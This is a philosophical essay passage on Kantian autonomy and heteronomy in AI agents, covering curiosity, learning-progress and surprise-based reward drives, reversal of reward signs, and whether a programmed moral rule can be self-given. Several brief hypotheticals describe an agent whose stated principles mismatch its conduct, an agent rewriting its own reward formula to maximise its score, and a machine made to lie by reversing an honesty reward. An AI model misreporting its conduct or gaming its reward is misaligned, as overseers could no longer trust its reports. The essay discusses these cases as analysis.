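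In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) argues that an agent can be autonomous whether it invented its own goals or its builders fixed them before it first acted. He calls an agent autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization to act on someone's behalf that the person can revoke. By this criterion, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. Owning a machine, or being able to switch it off, does not by itself amount to a mandate.

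The agent in Little-Zoo arguably meets some of these criteria and fails others.

| Source | What autonomy requires | The agent in Little-Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno | Goals that come from the agent's own motivations | Probably passes, if a rule for preferring goals counts as a motivation |
| Hooker and Kim | Coherent reasons that explain what it does | Fails, unless we can credit it with reasons |
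| Sigaud and colleagues | Setting its own goals and learning from its own signals | Passes, if picking from a list counts as setting |
| Yamada (strong autonomy) | Setting and revising its own goals and values | Fails, because its rule for choosing goals is fixed |
| Rafiee and Sutton | Criteria of success that arise from its own organization | Fails |
| Scheunemann and colleagues (self-making) | No outside hand in its making | Fails |
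| Dias Ferreira | Nobody with a revocable mandate over it | Depends on its legal and practical situation |

Better engineering would change some of these verdicts. A later version might invent goals that nobody had listed, or rewrite its rule for choosing among them. But if the demand for self-making covers the agent's whole history, no version could meet it, because somebody built the first one. Dias Ferreira's verdict could change without any engineering. If the researchers gave up their authority over the agent, he would classify it as autonomous, provided that it counted as an agent, even though its code, its 25,000 goals and its formula for progress were unchanged.

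## Whether curiosity, novelty and learning-progress drives are heteronomous

In Kant's moral sense, "heteronomous" describes what a will's principle rests on, so it applies only to something with a will. We therefore have to ask first whether a machine that computes learning progress acts on principles at all, and only then whether learning progress is the wrong sort of ground for them.

### Whether the machine has a will

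The agent in Little-Zoo mostly practiced the goals on which its success rate was changing fastest. An engineer can state this as a rule and use it to predict what the agent will do next, but the agent itself had only estimates of its progress and a sampling procedure that turned them into choices. Nothing in the agent represented this rule or any other law, so it had no will in Kant's sense.

In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker ask whether robots might have a will, since they act on programmed or learned rules. They answer that a robot more plausibly follows its rules blindly than acts on a representation of them. This is clearly true of the Little-Zoo agent.

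An agent can represent something, such as a lion or the lack of water, and still not be autonomous, as Kant's view of animals shows. According to Naragon's *Kant on Descartes and the Brutes*, Kant credited animals with representations, feelings and desires, and in a note to the *Critique of Judgement* (5:464) he rejected Descartes's claim that they are machines. Yet he denied them freedom. He says in the first *Critique* that sensible impulses can necessitate an animal's power of choice but only affect a human being's (quoted at length in Manna and Nath 2021, *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). A hungry dog represents the meat and goes to it, but it doesn't represent the principle "eat when hungry", so it can't ask whether to follow it.

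Kant would probably have ranked a robot below the dog. Lecture notes that Naragon quotes record him as holding that "matter cannot have representations". Engineers routinely speak of the representations inside a network, but even if they are right, that would only put the robot on the same level as the dog.

Only the heteronomy of efficient causes therefore applies to curious machines of this kind, and it applies equally to thermostats and thunderstorms. It is a category mistake to call the machines' drives either heteronomous or autonomous in the moral sense.

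Writers on Kant and AI often call machines heteronomous anyway. Sanwoolu (2025) applies the term to machine outputs because "their source of law is from external programming". Manna and Nath attribute a heteronomous will to artificial agents because programmers choose commands that will please the users. But if the users' pleasure is anyone's determining ground, it is the programmer's. The machine has not adopted it, and a formula for learning progress doesn't include it.

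Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, notes that machines seem to operate only by hypothetical imperatives, which would make them heteronomous, but do not seem to choose freely between hypothetical and categorical ones. He suggests that they may be heteronomous in a derivative sense, as tools of beings who set ends. We call a diet healthy in a similar way, because of what it does for the person who eats it. This use of the word is harmless, but it describes the engineer's principle, not the drive. Two engineers might install the same learning-progress formula, one because she hopes to sell the robot and the other because she promised a rescue service a machine that could learn its way around ruined buildings.

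### Agents that state and revise principles

Language-model agents, which combine a large language model with software for planning, memory and tool use, are a harder case. Such an agent can write down a rule, apply it to a situation nobody foresaw, identify a conflict with another rule and propose a revision. Developers have begun to address principles to the models themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, which "is written with Claude as its primary audience". In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret the spirit of the text.

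The claim that an agent like this follows its rules blindly is less convincing. Rewriting a sentence in its instructions can change its conduct in a way that depends on what the sentence means, and a paraphrase can have much the same effect. That is at least close to acting on the representation of a rule. Dieter Schönecker, in his own chapter of the collection, denies that practical reason can be artificial, but he does not rely on two familiar arguments for this conclusion. One is that computers have only rules, whereas applying a rule takes judgment, which can't always follow a further rule. The other is that thinking requires a self-conscious "I". He allows that a system might think, in the sense of combining contents, with only a control unit.

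But an agent that states a principle and applies it correctly may still be acting for some other reason. It might write "I check every source before I cite it" while its training leads it to cite whatever looks persuasive. People deceive themselves about their principles too, so such a mismatch would not prove that the agent has no will, but it does make the agent's own statements weak evidence.

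Some writers raise consciousness as a further difficulty. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) distinguish three senses of autonomy. A self-driven system keeps going without human feedback. An authentic system acts in ways that reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A self-governing system, which they associate with Kant, follows rules it has made for itself, and they think this requires some form of consciousness. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but much more capable systems have appeared since.

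Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, consider those later systems and still deny that they are persons. They use John Rawls's account, on which a person has the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They think that neither capacity requires feeling and that engineers might deliberately build both into a future system, though neither is likely to appear by itself. They add that a person exercises these capacities over a complete life, and it is hard to say that a model instance does so when it runs for several minutes. Maxims raise a similar problem because they are standing policies. An agent needs some continuity, perhaps through stored memories, before we can say that it holds one.

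Kant allowed for a case between the animal and the moral agent. In a note at 6:26 of the *Religion*, he imagines a supremely rational being that needs incentives from objects of inclination before it can choose anything. It might reason brilliantly about how to get those objects without suspecting that a moral law exists. A language-model agent could be like this. It would have a will in the minimal sense of acting on principles, and all of its principles would be heteronomous. Calling it heteronomous would then be accurate but would not imply a failing, since the agent could not have done otherwise.

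A curiosity drive can enter such an agent in two ways. Developers might reward the model for novelty during training. The reward is then one of the causes that shaped the model, and the model need not have any principle about novelty. Or the agent might decide, while planning its work, to concentrate on whatever topic it is learning fastest, and treat the speed of its learning as a reason. Only in the second case has the agent incorporated the drive into a maxim, so only then is there a principle to classify.

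### Reversing the sign of the reward

Suppose an agent does have a will, and its maxim is "Pursue whatever I am learning fastest." The matter of this maxim is the agent's own learning. To test whether the maxim's authority rests on this matter, we can imagine reversing the sign in the formula for the underlying drive, so that the agent loses by improving instead of gaining.

If the sign of the reward is reversed, the robot that can push blocks or watch a screen of random dots gets -0.15 instead of 0.15 for its first improvement with the blocks, and still gets 0 for the dots. It now stays in front of the screen, where it will never learn anything. If the robot could have a maxim, it might be to stay wherever it is learning nothing. It would get an even higher reward by forgetting what it knew. Its memory, predictions and method of comparing options are the same as before the reversal.

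Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues carried out a reversal of this kind in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using surprise instead of learning progress. Their agents estimated the probability p of each situation from what they had met so far. A surprise-avoiding agent received log p as its reward, and a surprise-seeking agent received −log p. With natural logarithms, a situation with a probability of 0.01 gives the avoider a reward of about −4.6 and the seeker about 4.6. For a situation with a probability of 0.5, the rewards are only about −0.7 and 0.7.

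In a maze, the surprise-seeking agent learned to reach the goal, while the surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still. In another world, where butterflies moved about at random, the surprise-avoiding agent did better. It caught the butterflies because this made its surroundings more predictable, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. Neither agent received any reward for reaching the goal or catching butterflies. The researchers used these outcomes to measure success, and whether seeking or avoiding surprise looked intelligent depended on the world they had built.

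Wanting predictability is not a malfunction either. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) bases a drive to avoid surprise on the way living things struggle to keep their surroundings orderly. With no other reward, its agents learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling.

Two agents could therefore reason equally well and hold opposite maxims, one seeking progress and the other stagnation. Neither could show that the other was mistaken just by citing its own drive. Kant's argument relies on this kind of contingency, which an engineer can demonstrate here by editing one line of code. The maxim "Pursue whatever I am learning fastest" depends on a constitution that a rational being might not have, so it is material, and an agent that acts on it wills heteronomously.

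The stagnant agent may well be irrational, as a defender of curiosity could argue, since an agent that learns nothing will fail at most of what it attempts. But then its reason to learn comes from its other aims or from the duty to develop one's capacities, as the student's did on her second night, and it would have this reason whether its drive was toward learning or away from it.

To tell whether a principle is material, we have to ask whether it is still justified after the reward is reversed. A change in behavior doesn't settle this, because an engineer can also reverse a reward for honesty and produce a machine that lies. If Kant is right, "Do not make promises you intend to break" still binds that machine, provided it has a will, because its new maxim could not be a law for everyone. But when the curiosity drive is reversed, the old maxim gives the agent no reason to go on learning.

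Letting the agent choose the sign does not remove the contingency. Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chose before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise, learning from experience which choice worked better. It rated each choice by how far the variety of situations it met differed, in either direction, from what an agent acting at random would meet. If random action gave a variety score of 2, for example, a score of 3 would count as a 50% difference and a score of 1.5 as 25%. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze. But the standard by which it chose also has a sign, and if that sign were reversed, the agent would try to make as little difference to its world as a random agent does.

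The argument applies whether or not the reward is a pleasure. If the agent enjoys learning, another rational being might not, so the maxim is not a law. The reward might instead be only a number that adjusts the settings of an agent that feels nothing. If that agent still has a will and has made learning its end, its maxim is not a law either, because another rational being might have a different end. Theorem I, that no principle resting on a desired object can be a practical law, covers both agents.

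Theorem II, which brings material principles under self-love, does not apply to an agent that feels nothing, because such an agent has no agreeable life to promote. The agent would be heteronomous without self-love. Kant did not allow for this combination, since he thought pleasure or displeasure always accompanies desire (6:211). If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that an unfeeling system could have a conception of the good, the combination is possible.

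### Where a principle comes from and what it rests on

The table separates a principle's origin from its ground. Many arguments about machine autonomy treat the origin as the ground. Every entry assumes that the agent has a will and has adopted the principle in question.

| | Material ground | Formal ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Inner origin** | The agent's own processor computes a curiosity bonus, and the agent makes learning its aim because learning attracts it | The agent works out for itself that deceitful promises could not be a universal law, and refuses to make them for that reason |
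| **Outer origin** | An operator rewards the agent for sorting parcels, and the agent sorts them to get the reward | A teacher tells the agent not to make deceitful promises, and the agent keeps to this because it sees that the opposite could not be a law |

For Kant, both principles in the material column are heteronomous and both in the formal column are autonomous, whether they began inside or outside the agent. He says at 6:477 that virtue can and must be taught, which all but commits him to this view. A child may at first keep her promises to please her father. Years later she may keep them because she understands what is wrong with breaking them, so the ground of the rule has changed although its origin has not.

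Most engineering definitions don't draw Kant's distinction between material and formal principles. Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward internal or external according to its origin. Their distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation concerns the kind of reward, and both kinds are material in Kant's sense if an agent adopts a principle for the sake of the reward. Authenticity, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define it, doesn't capture Kant's distinction either. Two copies of a curious robot with different histories may come to prefer different activities, and each preference will reflect that robot's own experience, but this doesn't make either preference a law.

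Dias Ferreira agrees with Kant that a desire's origin doesn't determine whether acting on it is heteronomous, but his test, whether anyone retains authority over the agent, differs from Kant's. If an operator gives up all authority over the parcel-sorting agent and it keeps sorting for the sake of the reward, its principle is still material, and therefore heteronomous on Kant's view.

Sutton and Barto's boundary comes closest to Kant's because both depend on a capacity of the agent, not on location. That capacity is control for Sutton and Barto and lawgiving for Kant. A person can't change the moral law at will, so by Sutton and Barto's rule it would belong to her environment, along with her reward and her muscles, but Kant thinks it is the one law that comes from her own will.

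The two lines also fall in different places if an agent gains control of its reward. If it can rewrite its curiosity formula whenever it likes, the formula is on the agent's side of Sutton and Barto's boundary. But if the agent rewrites the formula to get the highest score, it is acting on the principle "do whatever scores most", which is as material as the principle it replaced.

### The objection from evolution

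Some philosophers think that animals have "preference autonomy", meaning they have preferences and can act on them, and that this is a precondition of moral autonomy. Benossi and Bernecker suggest that preference autonomy may be a precondition only because nobody forces or programs an animal's impulses into it. But even if a robot behaved as though it had desires, they argue, its behavior would result directly or indirectly from our programming.

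The obvious objection is that our drives were installed too. Natural selection favored ancestors who explored, and parents and teachers shaped our drives further. Hooker and Kim quote the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge as saying that genes, upbringing and society have conditioned people in ways that restrict their choices. If installed drives make a machine's principles heteronomous, they should make ours heteronomous too.

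A designer has purposes and evolution does not, but this difference does not affect what an agent's principle rests on. Shepherds bred the sheepdog's ancestors for herding because they wanted help with their flocks, yet it is hard to believe that the dog's urge to circle sheep is less its own than a wolf's urge to circle deer. A designer's purposes do matter for other questions, such as who is to blame when a machine causes harm, or whether its makers are exploiting it.

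The objection from evolution therefore succeeds against the contrast between natural and programmed drives, but it does not show that a machine's curiosity is self-governing. Kant already regards a principle based on human curiosity as heteronomous, so if the machine's curiosity is like the student's, its maxim is heteronomous too, as hers was on the first night.

The objection also has a more ambitious version. If installing a drive doesn't disqualify it, perhaps installing a moral principle doesn't disqualify that either, and an engineer could give a machine the moral law.

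### Whether a programmed moral rule can be self-given

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that people who want to build moral machines on Kantian lines face a dilemma. If the machine can only follow its rules, it lacks the freedom Kant requires. If it is free, it can act wrongly, which its builders do not want, and they would also have wronged it by creating it merely as a means to their own ends. White sets out this dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot* in order to answer it.

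Tonkens holds that a programmed will is heteronomous because sources outside reason guide it, much as an "unchallengeable inclination" would. White agrees that an agent is not autonomous if its rules come from outside and other people judge its conduct from outside. He finds the phrase "moral governor", one roboticist's name for a built-in system of restraints, close to a contradiction in terms. But he thinks another kind of machine is possible, in which moral judgment grows out of many abilities working together. He argues that Kant's ethics would require us to build fully autonomous agents of this kind rather than forbid it.

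A will isn't heteronomous merely because its rule came from outside, as the pupil's did from her teacher, or because it can't disobey. Kant's holy will can't act wrongly, yet he says at 4:439 that its maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy. Tonkens's machine lacks any grasp of why it should obey. If it would follow "always lie" just as readily had someone typed that instead, it isn't following its rule because of the rule's form.

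Benossi and Bernecker doubt that a robot could be a holy will, because its rules can conflict. A self-driving car, for instance, may have one rule to protect human life and another to keep its passengers comfortable. So if robots have wills, those wills must resemble ours. But they argue that a robot could not give itself the moral law, because the law would come from an "alien hand" whether engineers hard-wired it or the robot learned it. The phrase is from Kant's discussion of the thinking automaton, which concerns the causes of actions, not the grounds of principles, and even there his argument does not depend on the alien hand. And if learning a law from someone else disqualified an agent, nobody raised by parents could be autonomous.

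Benossi and Bernecker have a better argument, which draws on Kleingeld and Willaschek's account of autonomy. On their reading, we need not invent the moral law, but we must make it binding on ourselves, and robots seem unable to do this. This requirement is the right one because it concerns the agent's relation to the law rather than the law's history. But they say little about why no robot could meet it, except to admit that we have no idea what it would take to build one that did.

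For Hooker and Kim, by contrast, a machine's rule can be its own no matter who wrote it, provided that coherent reasons explain the machine's behavior. They test those reasons with a version of Kant's universal-law formula. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has a separate instruction for each route and hour, telling it to use its siren for patients who are not in danger. Each instruction applies so rarely that every ambulance could follow it without harm. But the reason behind all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, other drivers would stop giving way. The test therefore has to apply to the general reason rather than the narrow instructions. For a curious agent, this means testing the principle "Pursue whatever I am learning fastest" rather than a harmless-looking instruction such as "Practice growing lions now."

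Hooker and Kim go too far in holding that unethical behavior is not an exercise of agency at all. That would mean a thief never really acts, and it revives Sidgwick's complaint that wrongdoers could not be blamed. Their standard for autonomy is also too weak, since they count an agent as autonomous when its reasons are coherent enough for everyone to act on. The student's maxim on her first night, with a proviso for other people's claims, would meet this standard without being a practical law, so for Kant a will that rests on it can still be heteronomous.

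Schönecker gives two reasons why no computer could hold the moral law as its own. The first, which he treats as obvious, is that practical reason is free, while the laws of physics determine what computers do. But Kant thinks natural laws also determine what human beings do as they appear in time. On his view, we know we are free only because we are conscious of the moral law as binding on us. The argument from physics therefore can't settle whether a computer could be free until we know whether a machine could have that consciousness.

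Schönecker's second argument addresses this point. He reads Kant as saying that finite beings recognize the law's binding force through the feeling of respect, and he argues that computers can't recognize it because they have no feelings. He supports the claim about computers with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has never seen any. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like. The example may show that a physical description leaves out experience. But a complete description of Mary's own brain would leave out her experience too, so the example doesn't show which physical things have experiences. It therefore can't establish that computers feel nothing, though Schönecker may be right that they don't.

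The feeling of respect also presupposes something for the law to restrain, and Kant says at 5:76 that a being free of all sensibility would not feel respect. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* that moral reasoning, for Kant, involves both a conflict between a person's inclinations and the law and the ability to turn her own maxims into laws. A machine with no inclinations would have no such conflict, so a curiosity drive might bring it closer to moral agency as we know it by giving it an inclination that it ought sometimes to resist.

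Sanwoolu avoids the dispute by separating alignment from agency. Designers can use the universal-law formula to choose rules for a system without supposing that the system is a moral agent. This is sensible, but the system would then act only in conformity with duty, like Kant's shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of trade, and it would lack even the shopkeeper's self-interested reasons.

A programmed moral rule could therefore be self-given if the agent came to hold it for its form, though nobody has shown that a machine can do so. It would also be hard to tell whether one had. An agent might explain perfectly why deceitful promises cannot be a universal law because its training rewarded such explanations. Engineers could test the agent by rewarding deceit instead. If it then abandoned its principle, that would not prove it had only ever followed the reward, just as a brain injury that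 makes an honest woman lie does not show that she was never honest.
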